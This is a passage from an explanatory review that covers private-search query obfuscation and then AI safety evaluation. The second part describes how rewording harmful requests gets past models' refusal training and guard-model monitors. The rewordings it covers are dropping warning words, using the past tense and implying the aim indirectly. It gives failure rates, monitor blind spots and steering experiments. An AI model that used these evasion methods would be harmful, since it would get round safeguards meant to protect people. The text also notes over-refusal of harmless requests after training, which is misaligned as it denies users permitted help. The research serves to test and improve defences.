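Suppose a collection has 10,000 pages, of which 100 match "herpes", 800 match "infectious disease" and 40 match both. For the query "infectious disease", k is 800/40, or 20, so the results contain 19 other pages for every herpes page. Its g is 8%, compared with 1% for "herpes", so it is eight times as general. It also finds only 40 of the 100 herpes pages.

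A query can have a high k without being general. One that matches 100 pages, five of them about herpes, also has a k of 20, but it is no more general than "herpes" and is mostly about a different subject. That may suit an inventor who only wants to keep the engine from inferring the invention. Someone with an embarrassing illness would probably prefer queries several times as general as their own. For a citizen of a totalitarian state, the designers suggest a fixed minimum for g, so that no query is specific enough to attract attention.

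The program can count the pages that match a private query of several words in two ways. For "big bad wolf", it can count the pages that contain all three words, which are mostly about the fairy tale, or every page that contains the rarest word, including all the pages about wolves. The second method is stricter because it makes the private query look more common, so its substitutes have to be more general.

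At the mildest setting, which only required substitutes to be more general than the private query, ten substitutes found about 31 of the 50 wanted pages under the lenient count and 21 under the strict one. The WordNet version had found nearly 13 at its best. Under the strict count, the number of pages found roughly halved each time the required generality doubled. With ten substitutes at least twice as general as the private query, the new program did about as well as the WordNet version at its mildest setting. When the substitutes had to be at least four times as general, it needed 50 of them to do as well.

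Sending more queries finds more pages, but at the more demanding settings a user had to send about five times as many queries to find twice as many pages. The designers thought that finding nearly all the pages might take hundreds or thousands of queries.

Some of the improvement came from hiding less of the original query. For one two-word test query, the WordNet substitutes found none of the wanted pages at any setting. The statistical program did much better, but one of its substitutes was one of the two original words. The designers weren't sure which version revealed more, and thought the user should decide.

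The researchers also tested the program on Google, using 12 private queries with 50 substitutes each. About 30 volunteers let their browsers send the searches, so that Google couldn't easily tell which ones belonged together. At the mildest setting for k, the program recovered nine or ten of Google's top ten results for most of the private queries. Collecting the sample pages took about six weeks, and the searches took another week.

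### The same pages or equally good ones

Counting how many of the original 50 pages come back may be too harsh a test. Someone who wants to know how to treat herpes doesn't need those particular pages, and a general query may find good pages that the private query would have missed. The designers made this point, but they couldn't test it because nobody had judged which pages were relevant to their 95 queries.

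Faggioli and Ferro, in *Query Obfuscation for Information Retrieval through Differential Privacy*, used two standard test collections in which people had judged which documents were relevant to each query. They generated 20 substitutes for each query with the WordNet method and retrieved 100 documents with each substitute. With a common word-matching search engine, these documents included 42.0% of the relevant ones in the first collection and 44.5% in the second. The top 100 results for the original query included 41.0% and 45.4%, so the user lost almost nothing by this measure.

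The comparison favours the substitutes, because 20 searches can return up to 2,000 documents and the original query was allowed only 100. Most users care more about whether the first few results are good after the program has sorted them. De Faveri, in *Towards Query Obfuscation Strategies for Information Retrieval*, measured this with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. With the WordNet method, the score fell from 0.477 to 0.423 in one collection (11%) and from 0.675 to 0.557 in the other (17%). These losses are much smaller than the 2013 experiment would suggest.

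The test queries also differed, since Faggioli and Ferro used ordinary benchmark questions and the 2013 queries came from people looking for sensitive subjects. Faggioli and Ferro also chose substitutes that were neither too close to the original query nor too far from it. The results are still compatible, because general queries will often miss a particular document but may find nearly as good an answer to a common question on other pages.

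That answer depends on the user's computer sorting the results. The search engine returns a mix of useful and useless documents, and the computer can separate them only because it still has the private query.

### What users considered safe

The 2015 program's designers tested whether its substitutes felt private to thirty engineering students in Greece. They gave the students ten private queries, asked them to imagine wanting to keep each one secret, and had them mark the substitutes that would expose them. At the study's strictest settings, the students considered between 88.5% and 99.2% of the substitutes safe.

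The students often disagreed about which substitutes were unsafe. Pairs of students gave the same answer 75% to 93% of the time, but much of this agreement came from everyone calling most substitutes safe. After correcting for chance, agreement was only 0.23 to 0.56 on the kappa scale, where 1 means perfect agreement. The designers concluded that users should check the list before the program sends anything.

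The designers combined the students' ratings with the share of wanted pages found, and by that measure the program was most useful when its substitutes were about two to four times as general as the private query. But the ratings show how comfortable people felt, and the students already knew each secret when they judged whether a substitute gave it away. A search engine's operator doesn't know the secret, but may see many substitutes at once and be able to compare them with millions of other people's searches.

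### What an observer could recover

The designers' privacy analysis assumes an observer who knows that a query is a substitute but can't link it to other queries. If the query is "hormone", the original could be any of the 138 terms that the program replaces with it, such as "cortisone". On average, a substitute term had about 319 possible originals, and these numbers multiply when a query contains several terms.

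These counts overstate the protection, because some of the possibilities are much likelier than others. The designers discuss the substitute "manufacturer portable device", which could stand for an Apple tablet or a Nokia tablet. They argue, correctly, that the observer can't rule out Nokia just because Apple is more popular. But an observer who always guesses the most popular option will often be right, so the rare alternatives give little protection to people with common secrets.

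The observer can guess the private query much more easily if several substitutes clearly come from the same person. Someone who searches for infectious diseases, skin problems and viruses within a minute is probably interested in something that is all three. The designers concede that an observer who knows the method and has many or all of the substitutes might be able to work out the private query. They recommend adding random queries and sending each substitute by a different route, such as a separate connection through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. Users can also reveal what they were looking for by clicking on the herpes pages in the results. Faggioli and Ferro mention this problem but leave it to other tools.

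Bollegala, Machide and Kawarabayashi (2019), in *Anonymising Queries by Semantic Decomposition*, tested an observer who does see all the substitutes together. Their program, which is similar to the scrambler, replaces a one-word query with related words that need not be more general. It represents each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space where words with similar meanings are close together. It moves the query word's point by a random amount, sends the words nearest to the new position, and can add unrelated words as distractors. The simulated observer sorts all the words it receives into clusters, picks the tightest cluster and guesses that the query was the word closest to its centre.

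Without distractors, the observer recovered the private query 19% of the time at the highest noise level in that test, and more often at lower levels. With 20 or 40 distractors, the success rate dropped sharply.

Bollegala and colleagues also worked out how privacy and usefulness are related when the program sends one related word and no distractors. They define anonymity, α, as 1 minus the similarity between the private word and the word sent. Reconstructability, ρ, is the share of the private query's results that the user gets back. For related words that are about equally common, their model gives

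log ρ = a − bα,

where a and b are constants for a given private query and b is positive. Each equal step towards more anonymity therefore multiplies the share of results recovered by the same fraction. This resembles the halving that Arampatzis and colleagues measured, though their scale counts doublings of generality. In a separate test with 109 queries, the sets of words that recovered more of the results also led the observer to the private query more often. Distractors made that trade-off less severe, at the price of more searches.

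The low success rates with distractors are less reassuring than they look, because this observer was easy to fool. In one published example, the private query was "Hitler", and the program sent words including "nazi", "führer" and "wehrmacht", along with a list of American place names. The observer's guesses included "albany", "smith" and "rifle", though almost any human reader would have guessed "Hitler".

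### Testing the scrambler directly

Faggioli and Ferro compared the WordNet method with programs based on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a randomised program's output can reveal about its input. These programs also add noise to a word's position and send a word close to the result. For any two words w and w′ and any substitute s, the limit is

Pr(w becomes s) ≤ e^(ε × d(w, w′)) × Pr(w′ becomes s),

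where d is the distance in meaning between the two words. With a small ε, two words with similar meanings are almost equally likely to produce the same substitute, so the observer can't tell which one the user had in mind. This takes a lot of noise, which makes the search results worse.

As a rough measure of privacy, the researchers used a language model to score how close the substitutes were in meaning to the original query, with 1 meaning identical. The WordNet method scored 0.487 and 0.509 on the two collections. The differential privacy program they found most promising scored 0.382 and 0.215 with ε set to 15, while its first ten results were about as good. At an ε of 50, however, two of the other programs sent queries almost identical to the originals, even though they still satisfied the formal definition of differential privacy.

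A similarity score doesn't show whether anyone could identify the private query. In *Measuring Actual Privacy of Obfuscated Queries in Information Retrieval*, De Faveri, Faggioli and Ferro therefore simulated an observer trying to identify it. The observer receives 50 substitutes for each private query and has a log of 750,000 AOL searches, to which the researchers added the private queries. A language model converts every query into a list of numbers. The observer averages the lists for the 50 substitutes and ranks the logged searches by how close their lists are to that average. The researchers estimated the risk from observers who make one guess, ten guesses, or as many as they need to be right.

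For the WordNet method, the risk that an observer could name the private query in one guess was about equal to the usefulness of the search, measured by nDCG@10. If a search scored 0.5 for usefulness, the observer therefore had roughly an even chance of guessing correctly. De Faveri and colleagues also give each method an overall score, which compares usefulness with risk as the user changes the privacy setting. The score is positive when usefulness is greater and negative when risk is greater. Changing the setting made almost no difference to the WordNet method, and its risk and usefulness stayed about equal, so it scored 0.000 even though there was a risk.

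Programs that add noise to a word's position did better. They had positive scores in every test, up to 0.430, so users got more usefulness for the same risk. Several programs that choose from a list of similar words scored below zero. A stricter successor to the 2015 scrambler bans synonyms and broader terms for the original words. Its scrambling was hard to reverse, but it lost more than 60% of the search quality. So the balance between privacy and usefulness depends on how a program chooses its substitutes as well as on how far they are from the original words.

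In the test, the observer saw all 50 substitutes as a group, which the scrambler's designers had tried to prevent by sending them separately, and the private query was guaranteed to be in the log. An observer would presumably do worse if the substitutes arrived one at a time, or if nobody had sent the private query before. But the observer in the test relied on a small language model from 2019 and a simple average, and a current model would probably make better guesses.

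Both simulated attacks also counted as successful only if the observer named the exact query. If the user wanted to know about treating herpes and the observer guessed "herpes symptoms", the guess would count as wrong, even though the observer had found out about the herpes.

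## Safety benchmarks whose harmful requests contain obvious warning words

An AI model looks safer than it is when the harmful requests in its test are easy to recognise. Developers often test refusals with a safety benchmark, which is a fixed list of harmful requests. A person or a second model judges the answers, and the failure rate is the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used safety benchmarks, make models look safer than they are. They say that the requests are full of alarming words that real attackers avoid, and that models refuse because of those words. Both authors work at Labelbox, which supplies human labellers to AI researchers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that existing datasets are poor.

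### Alarming words and repeated requests

Golchin and Wetter counted the most common words and phrases in the two lists. Many named a crime outright, and others announced a bad purpose in ordinary words, such as "without getting caught". The counts show that the wording is blunt and repetitive. Golchin and Wetter say even an unskilled attacker would rarely write like this, which is plausible. But they didn't compare the lists with real attacks, so the counts don't measure how far the wording is from that of actual misuse.

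One measure of repetition uses a language model to score how similar each request is to every other request in its list, with 1 meaning identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-duplicate at a threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its requests duplicated at that threshold, compared with 3.5% for the mathematics problems.

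Scores like these can exaggerate duplication, because two requests that open with the same words may look alike even if they ask for different things. But Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had already found real repetition in AdvBench. Of its 520 requests, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that has learned to refuse that request gets credit for it 24 times.

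### Ten models, with and without the warning words

Golchin and Wetter kept only one request from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207 from AdvBench, so repetition can't explain the main result. They also used the 200 standard requests in HarmBench and 288 from StrongREJECT, built by Souly and colleagues. They sent ten models the original requests, then versions that removed the warning words but kept the harmful purpose. The table gives the average failure rates.

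| Benchmark | Requests | Original wording | Warning words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

On AdvBench, the average number of harmful answers per model rose from about eight to about 181. The increase was large for every model on every list. The lowest failure rate after the change was 70.5%, for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench.

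The original scores were also a poor guide to which models would do best on the reworded requests. GPT-4o tied for the best result on the original HarmBench requests, failing on only 0.5%, but had the worst result on the reworded ones, failing on 89%. Grok 4 had by far the worst original score, at 36%, but was close to average on the reworded requests. Across the ten models, the correlation between the original and reworded failure rates is about 0.34 on AdvBench, −0.03 on HarmBench and 0.43 on StrongREJECT, though ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely.

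### Whether the answers were really harmful

A rise this large could be an illusion if the new versions asked for something milder, or if the models gave vague answers that a lenient judge counted as harmful. Souly and colleagues had shown that the second problem was common. They tried to reproduce a published attack with a reported success rate of 43% and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They proposed scoring each answer by

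score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. Human labellers rated 1,361 answers on a similar scale. A simple check for refusal phrases overrated the harm by an average of 0.48, while the new score was off by only 0.01.

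Golchin and Wetter had a language model write down the harmful purpose of each original request. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the answer served that purpose, how unsafe it was, and whether its details would work in the real world. An answer to an original request counted as a failure if it was unsafe, but an answer to a reworded request also had to be practical. This extra requirement made the reported increase in failures smaller.

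This procedure has weaknesses, though. GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the answers, so an error about a request's purpose in the rewording might recur in the judging. Golchin and Wetter report no separate human check that each new request kept its original purpose, and they checked this only indirectly, through the answers. The practicality test also removed very few cases, because GPT-5.1 rated at least 98% of the unsafe answers on each of the three lists as practical.

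Three human experts checked a sample of 100 answers. GPT-5.1's ratings matched the majority's on safety for 90 answers and on practicality for 94. Golchin and Wetter note that this is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, which averaged 82% and 77%. But it is easier to agree with the majority of three people than with any one of them, because a majority vote filters out one person's unusual ratings. The averages imply that the experts split two to one on safety for 27 of the 100 answers and on practicality for 34. As with the students who rated the query scrambler's substitutes, some of the agreement may also come from most answers falling into one category. The human check makes it unlikely that the whole increase is an error, but it doesn't support a figure as exact as 87.54%.

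### Whether the request was still the same

Some of the new versions also moved the request from the real world to an invented setting, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Removing an alarming word makes a request less explicit, but a new setting changes its stated context and may change what a reasonable reader thinks the person wants. Many people write fiction or design games, and an intent-based filter has some reason to treat their questions differently.

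Golchin and Wetter reasonably reply that an answer with details that work in the real world is dangerous whatever the setting of the question. This supports counting the answer as a failure, but it doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have depended on the missing words, or it may have recognised the subject and treated the request as acceptable because of its setting. Golchin and Wetter don't report results for the two changes separately. They also didn't test equally heavy rewrites that kept the alarming words, which would have shown how much of the effect came from rewriting alone.

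This experiment therefore does not fully support their conclusion that refusals depend largely on warning words. It does show that refusals can disappear when the wording and setting change, even though the answer still serves the original purpose. Karne's later test used some of the same requests but changed only how explicit they were, so it is better suited to finding the cause.

### Models without separate guards

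The ten models included Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the StrongREJECT test because Anthropic had retired the older model. Golchin and Wetter turned reasoning off or set it low where they could because they thought the task didn't need it. A model that reasons before answering has more chance to notice an unstated purpose, so the figures may be too high for the same models at full effort. The figures also predate current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

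Golchin and Wetter describe no guard model, activation probe or separate check on the answers. Some companies may have run filters in front of their models, but the results can't show what those filters did. The study is therefore about refusal training alone. An output filter might have stopped many of these answers, since GPT-5.1 could recognise them as unsafe when given the original purpose, but recognising them would have been harder without that information.

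### The past tense

Researchers already knew that a small change in wording could have a large effect on whether a model refuses. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests and used a language model to rewrite them in the past tense. They allowed up to 20 attempts per request and counted the model as failing if any attempt got a harmful answer. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1% to 88%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0% to 53%. With a single attempt, GPT-4o failed on 57% of the requests, so repeated tries explain only part of the increase.

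The results depended on which model judged the answers. GPT-4 was the judge for the figures above. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rate was 65% instead of 88% for GPT-4o, and 25% instead of 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because asking about the past can change what is being asked. Someone who asks how people used to commit a crime may want history, and a general account would answer them without helping anyone repeat the crime.

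Putting requests in the past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests contain more conspicuous words, which the models can detect in any tense. This fits Golchin and Wetter's explanation, although neither study tested it directly. Future-tense requests also got past the models less often than past-tense ones, succeeding 61% of the time with GPT-4o and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the models had only learned to refuse present-tense requests, the two tenses should have worked about equally well. The models may treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about the future.

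Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer and had separate filters that checked incoming requests. The filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones. The researchers had not tailored the wording to the filters, so the filters and the models apparently shared a weakness. The models' own failure rates were 84% for o1-mini and 78% for o1-preview, but many of the answers were less specific than a harmful user would want.

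Training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of such requests. Its failure rate on new past-tense requests fell from 74% to 0%, but it refused 22% of harmless requests on similar subjects, up from 3%.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, later found the same weakness in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models' share of safe answers fell from 40.0% for requests in the present tense to 15.6% for requests in the past tense. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, showed that this weakness is part of a wider sensitivity to grammatical form in 16 open models.

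### What the benchmarks were built to measure

Some of the criticism of HarmBench should be directed at how people use it. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to compare automated attack methods, and tested 18 of them on 33 models and defences. Each method writes its own wording for the harmful tasks on the list, so the list was never meant to imitate what attackers type. The benchmark also includes 100 contextual requests that come with background material, partly to make the test more realistic. Golchin and Wetter used only the standard requests, which follow the pattern of older lists such as AdvBench. Their criticism is fair when a developer sends a model those standard requests unchanged and presents the result as a measure of its safety.

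StrongREJECT's original failure rate is low partly because Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the leading models of the time already refused. They did this to measure how much difference an attack made, so the 3.54% failure rate doesn't estimate how often models answer harmful requests in general. Selecting requests this way may also favour wording that models easily recognise as harmful, but it doesn't explain a rise to 88%.

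Low failure rates also make it hard to tell models apart. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined results for 81 language models on HELM Safety, a public comparison. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, almost every model passed almost every request, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only the fourth set, HarmBench, still separated the models, with an average pass rate of 67%.

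Stewart and colleagues then tested whether one general tendency to refuse could explain which HarmBench requests each model passed. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Predictions were better when each model had separate scores for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The first two scores had a correlation of 0.785, so a model that refuses direct requests will usually do fairly well on requests with added context. This correlation is much stronger than those in Golchin and Wetter's results, possibly because a contextual request can still state the harmful task plainly.

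A low failure rate on a list like AdvBench is therefore evidence that a model refuses harmful requests when they are plainly worded. This is useful to know because some people will ask plainly, out of carelessness or because they don't expect a refusal. A high failure rate is more informative, because a model that answers requests whose harmful purpose is stated openly is unlikely to do better when the user leaves the purpose out. Grok 4, for example, answered 36% of the standard HarmBench requests as written.

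A low compliance rate on these benchmarks is much weaker evidence of how a model handles requests with an implied purpose, and it doesn't show whether the model refused because it understood the harm or because it recognised a word. It also doesn't show how often the model refuses harmless requests, which researchers measure with separate over-refusal benchmarks. Repeating the test doesn't fill these gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to measure.

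## The same 647 requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording

Golchin and Wetter could not separate the effect of softer wording from that of an invented setting. In September 2026, Karne published a more controlled test that varied how explicit each request was and tried to hold everything else constant. Karne also sent the same requests to a model and to seven separate filters, and so could check whether the filters caught the requests that the model would answer.

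### How the three versions were made

Karne started with 714 harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and Aegis 2.0, a dataset for training and testing guard models. The language model Claude Opus 5 rated how explicit each one was on a ten-point scale and wrote two more versions, so that every request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. An indirect version implies its aim, a direct version states it in neutral words, and a blunt version states it without softening it. Each original was kept unchanged as whichever of the three versions it already matched. Only 14 of the originals used in the study were indirect, so Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly all the indirect requests.

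Two language models checked each set. Both had to agree that the versions asked for the same thing in the same detail, and the average explicitness rating had to rise by at least two points from one version to the next. Of the 647 sets that passed, 242 needed more than one attempt.

The study keeps the amount of detail fixed, so it tests explicitness and not generality. It never replaces a specific term with a more general one, such as "herpes" with "infectious disease". It separates explicitness from stated context less cleanly, because an indirect version could also add a hypothetical or a pretext. Part of any effect may therefore come from the request's stated purpose.

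Two people examined 100 of the sets without knowing which version was which. One thought the three versions made the same request in 97 sets, and the other thought so in all 100. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets respectively. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38 and 33 sets, when guessing would give about 17. Most of the errors came from ranking the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the one between direct and blunt.

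Karne dropped 67 of the 714 requests. Claude refused to rewrite 29 of them, mostly about biology, so the study can't show how filters handle indirect questions about biological weapons. The other 38 didn't yield three clearly different versions, so the sample leans slightly towards requests that are easy to soften.

### What the model answered

The main target was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. It answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%) at least once in eight tries. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 27 blunt, 114 direct and 482 indirect requests.

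Gemma answered 28 times as many indirect requests as blunt ones, but the blunt versions can include an open statement of malice, which few people would type even if they felt it. Gemma answered just under five times as many indirect requests as direct ones, which is probably a better guide to how much a user gains by implying their aim instead of stating it.

All the requests were in English, and each was the first message of a conversation. Karne also turned off the models' reasoning and ran Gemma without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer normally adds). As with Golchin and Wetter's figures, the rates may therefore be lower for models that reason first and for commercial chatbots that can draw on earlier messages.

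For 344 of the requests, Gemma refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version. For 284 of these, it also refused the direct version every time and answered only the indirect one. These 344 requests matter most for judging the filters, because changing the wording was already enough to get past Gemma's own refusal training.

### Whether the softer request was a milder one

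Karne had two automated graders, one from HarmBench and one from StrongREJECT, judge each answer against the original request, to check that Gemma hadn't just given mild answers to milder requests. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Two people then read a sample of 200 answers alongside the original requests, without knowing that Gemma might have seen different wording. They judged whether each answer gave the user what the original request asked for in a usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they labelled, and the other for 194 of 200. By this test, the automated graders had underestimated how often the answers served the original aim.

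However, the annotators were told not to look anything up, so they could judge only whether an answer looked usable. That is enough for disinformation or abuse, where the text itself does the harm, but technical instructions can be specific, convincing and wrong. Karne also didn't test whether a user could have found the same information elsewhere. The results are strong evidence that Gemma answered the same question when it was asked more softly, but they don't measure how much real danger the answers added.

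### What the monitors flagged

The seven filters, which Karne calls monitors, assessed each request before the model answered it. Four were guard models: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, WildGuard from academic researchers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before classifying a request. Two were probes trained on Gemma's activations. The linear probe used only the last token of the request, while the attention probe learned which tokens across the prompt to weight most heavily.

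The seventh monitor, Latent Guard, also reads the protected model's activations but needs very little training data. It separately averages the activations for 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then scores a new request by which average its activations are closer to.

The ordinary prompts used to set each monitor's 1% threshold were opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Each monitor's threshold stayed the same for all three versions. The last column of the table counts the requests, out of 344, for which a monitor missed a version that Gemma answered.

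| Monitor | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording softened from blunt to direct to indirect. The indirect versions were the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 32 for the blunt versions and 20 for the direct ones. Length alone can't explain the pattern, because the monitors flagged the blunt versions more often than the shorter direct ones.

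OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the least sensitive to wording, partly because it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests. It can reason about a policy, which may also help it recognize implied aims. Its figures are the least certain, because its scores were so close to the maximum that tiny numerical differences decided some verdicts, and between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from one run to the next. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

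*GLiGuard* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own guard model, which misses some harm that is expressed indirectly and without obvious keywords.

Even among the indirect requests, the monitors flagged a smaller share of those that Gemma answered than of those it refused. The attention probe flagged 71% of the refused requests and 22% of the answered ones, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% and 4%, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 63% and 55%. An operator who looked only at the overall flag rate would therefore overestimate how much protection most of these monitors add.

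This gap could have a harmless explanation if Gemma answers the less serious requests and the monitors mostly catch the more serious ones. To test this, Karne divided the requests into eight kinds of harm. With their results pooled, the four guard models caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones, depending on the category. This weakens the harmless explanation but doesn't rule it out, because requests in the same category can still differ in severity.

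The number of misses also depends on which harmless messages are used to set the threshold. When Karne replaced WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, the monitors gave high scores to more of the harmless messages, so keeping false positives at 1% required higher thresholds. The monitors then missed between 258 and 330 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 to 321 with WildChat. An operator would therefore need to repeat the test on its own traffic.

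### Why the usual score hid the problem

Most evaluations summarise a filter's performance with AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the indirect requests, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but missed 177 of the 344 requests, and the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed 259.

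AUROC is the chance that a filter scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A filter can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful request if it may flag only 1% of harmless traffic. For example, if every harmful request scored higher than exactly 97% of harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.97, but all the harmful requests would fall below the threshold.

WildGuard catches many of the requests it missed when its threshold is lowered. It missed 80 of the 344 requests at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 39 at 10%. Karne stresses that the monitors still caught refused requests more often than answered ones at every threshold. For WildGuard, though, the difference at 10% was small, so its scores did contain useful information about indirect requests. But a 10% false-positive rate would mean 99,900 false alarms in the earlier hypothetical service. A lower threshold also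 doesn't fix every monitor, since Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 of the 344 requests at that rate.

### Why adding a second monitor helped little

Operators often combine filters, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. With each monitor at its own 1% threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts, and at that same false positive rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

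Keeping a pair within a total of 1% meant raising both thresholds. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, then missed 163 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging the two monitors' scores reduced this pair's misses to 133, and it was the only pair that beat the best single monitor this way.

Karne explains the result mainly by a shared blind spot, since 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The figures suggest that the stricter thresholds mattered more. If one monitor misses a of the 344 requests and another misses b, and their misses are unrelated, the expected number that both miss is

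344 × (a/344) × (b/344).

If their mistakes had been unrelated, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard at the stricter thresholds would together have missed 149 requests, compared with the 163 they actually missed. That is only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. A second monitor of the same kind is useful mainly to an operator who can accept more false positives.

Karne didn't test an output filter, but one might add more, since the two automated graders recognised harmful answers to most of the 344 requests. The graders did have the advantage of seeing the original wording.

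### How bluntness affects the model and the guard

To find out why the model and the monitors failed on the same requests, Karne looked at Gemma's activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests defines a direction, and a new request's position along that direction is its *harm reading*. Karne measured harm readings in standard deviations of ordinary prompts, so a reading of 2 means two standard deviations towards the harmful side.

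Among the requests that Gemma refused, the average harm reading was 4.9 for blunt wording, 3.9 for direct and 3.1 for indirect. Among those it answered, the average was between 1.2 and 1.5 for all three wordings. For the 344 requests that moved from one group to the other, the average reading was 3.8 lower in the version that Gemma answered than in the blunt version.

These readings also explain Latent Guard's poor result, since it uses the same harm direction. Its threshold for flagging a request was 2.1, above the average for answered requests and below the average for refused ones. Softer wording both lowered the score Latent Guard relies on and made Gemma more willing to answer.

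The evidence so far is a correlation, and something else about the requests could have changed both the readings and Gemma's behaviour. Karne therefore ran an intervention on Qwen3Guard, whose own harm reading also fell as the wording softened. For half the requests, Karne calculated the average change in the guard's activations between the indirect and the blunt version. That gave a direction e, representing bluntness, and an average distance s. Karne then took indirect requests from the other half, all of which Gemma had answered, and changed the guard's activations h at several layers to

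h + α × s × e.

The text of the request stayed the same. With α at 1, the activations moved as far as a blunt rewrite of the request would move them on average. The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged and the results for three comparison directions.

| Size of the shift (α) | Towards bluntness | Bluntness with the harm direction removed | Bluntness learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
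|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so the guard wasn't just reacting to any disturbance of its activations. Removing the harm direction from the shift weakened the effect but left much of it. Another comparison used 450 ordinary harmless requests that Claude had also written in three versions. Shifting the guard's activations by the difference between harmless indirect text and harmless blunt text made it flag 96% of the harmful requests. The shift also raised the guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, so this apparent measure of harm partly measures bluntness.

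Karne calls this consistent with the rest of the results, but not proof of the explanation. The experiment involved only one guard, and information about harm may lie along several directions, so removing one may not remove it all. The experiment also applied the shift only to harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether bluntness alone would make the guard flag a harmless request or would only strengthen signs of harm the guard already detects.

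Someone who openly states a harmful aim has given strong evidence of it, while an implied aim leaves more room for innocent explanations. A well-designed filter should therefore treat indirect requests as somewhat less suspicious. The main test can't show how much less, because all its requests came from lists of harmful ones. But phrasing a harmless request plainly doesn't make it evidence of bad intent, so the large effect of the direction learned from harmless text suggests that Qwen3Guard gives bluntness more weight than it deserves as evidence. Karne then retrained guards on all three wordings, which greatly reduced the weakness but caused some new false positives.

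### Whether a model can recognise harm and still answer

The fall in Gemma's harm reading suggests that Gemma partly failed to recognise the indirect requests as harmful. Earlier research gave more reason to hope that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it, in which case a suitable probe could catch the harmful requests they let through.

The hope comes largely from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Latent Guard. The researchers compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the fixed text that follows it, just before the reply begins. Activations at the end of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or complied with a harmful one, while those just before the reply clustered by whether the model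 refused.

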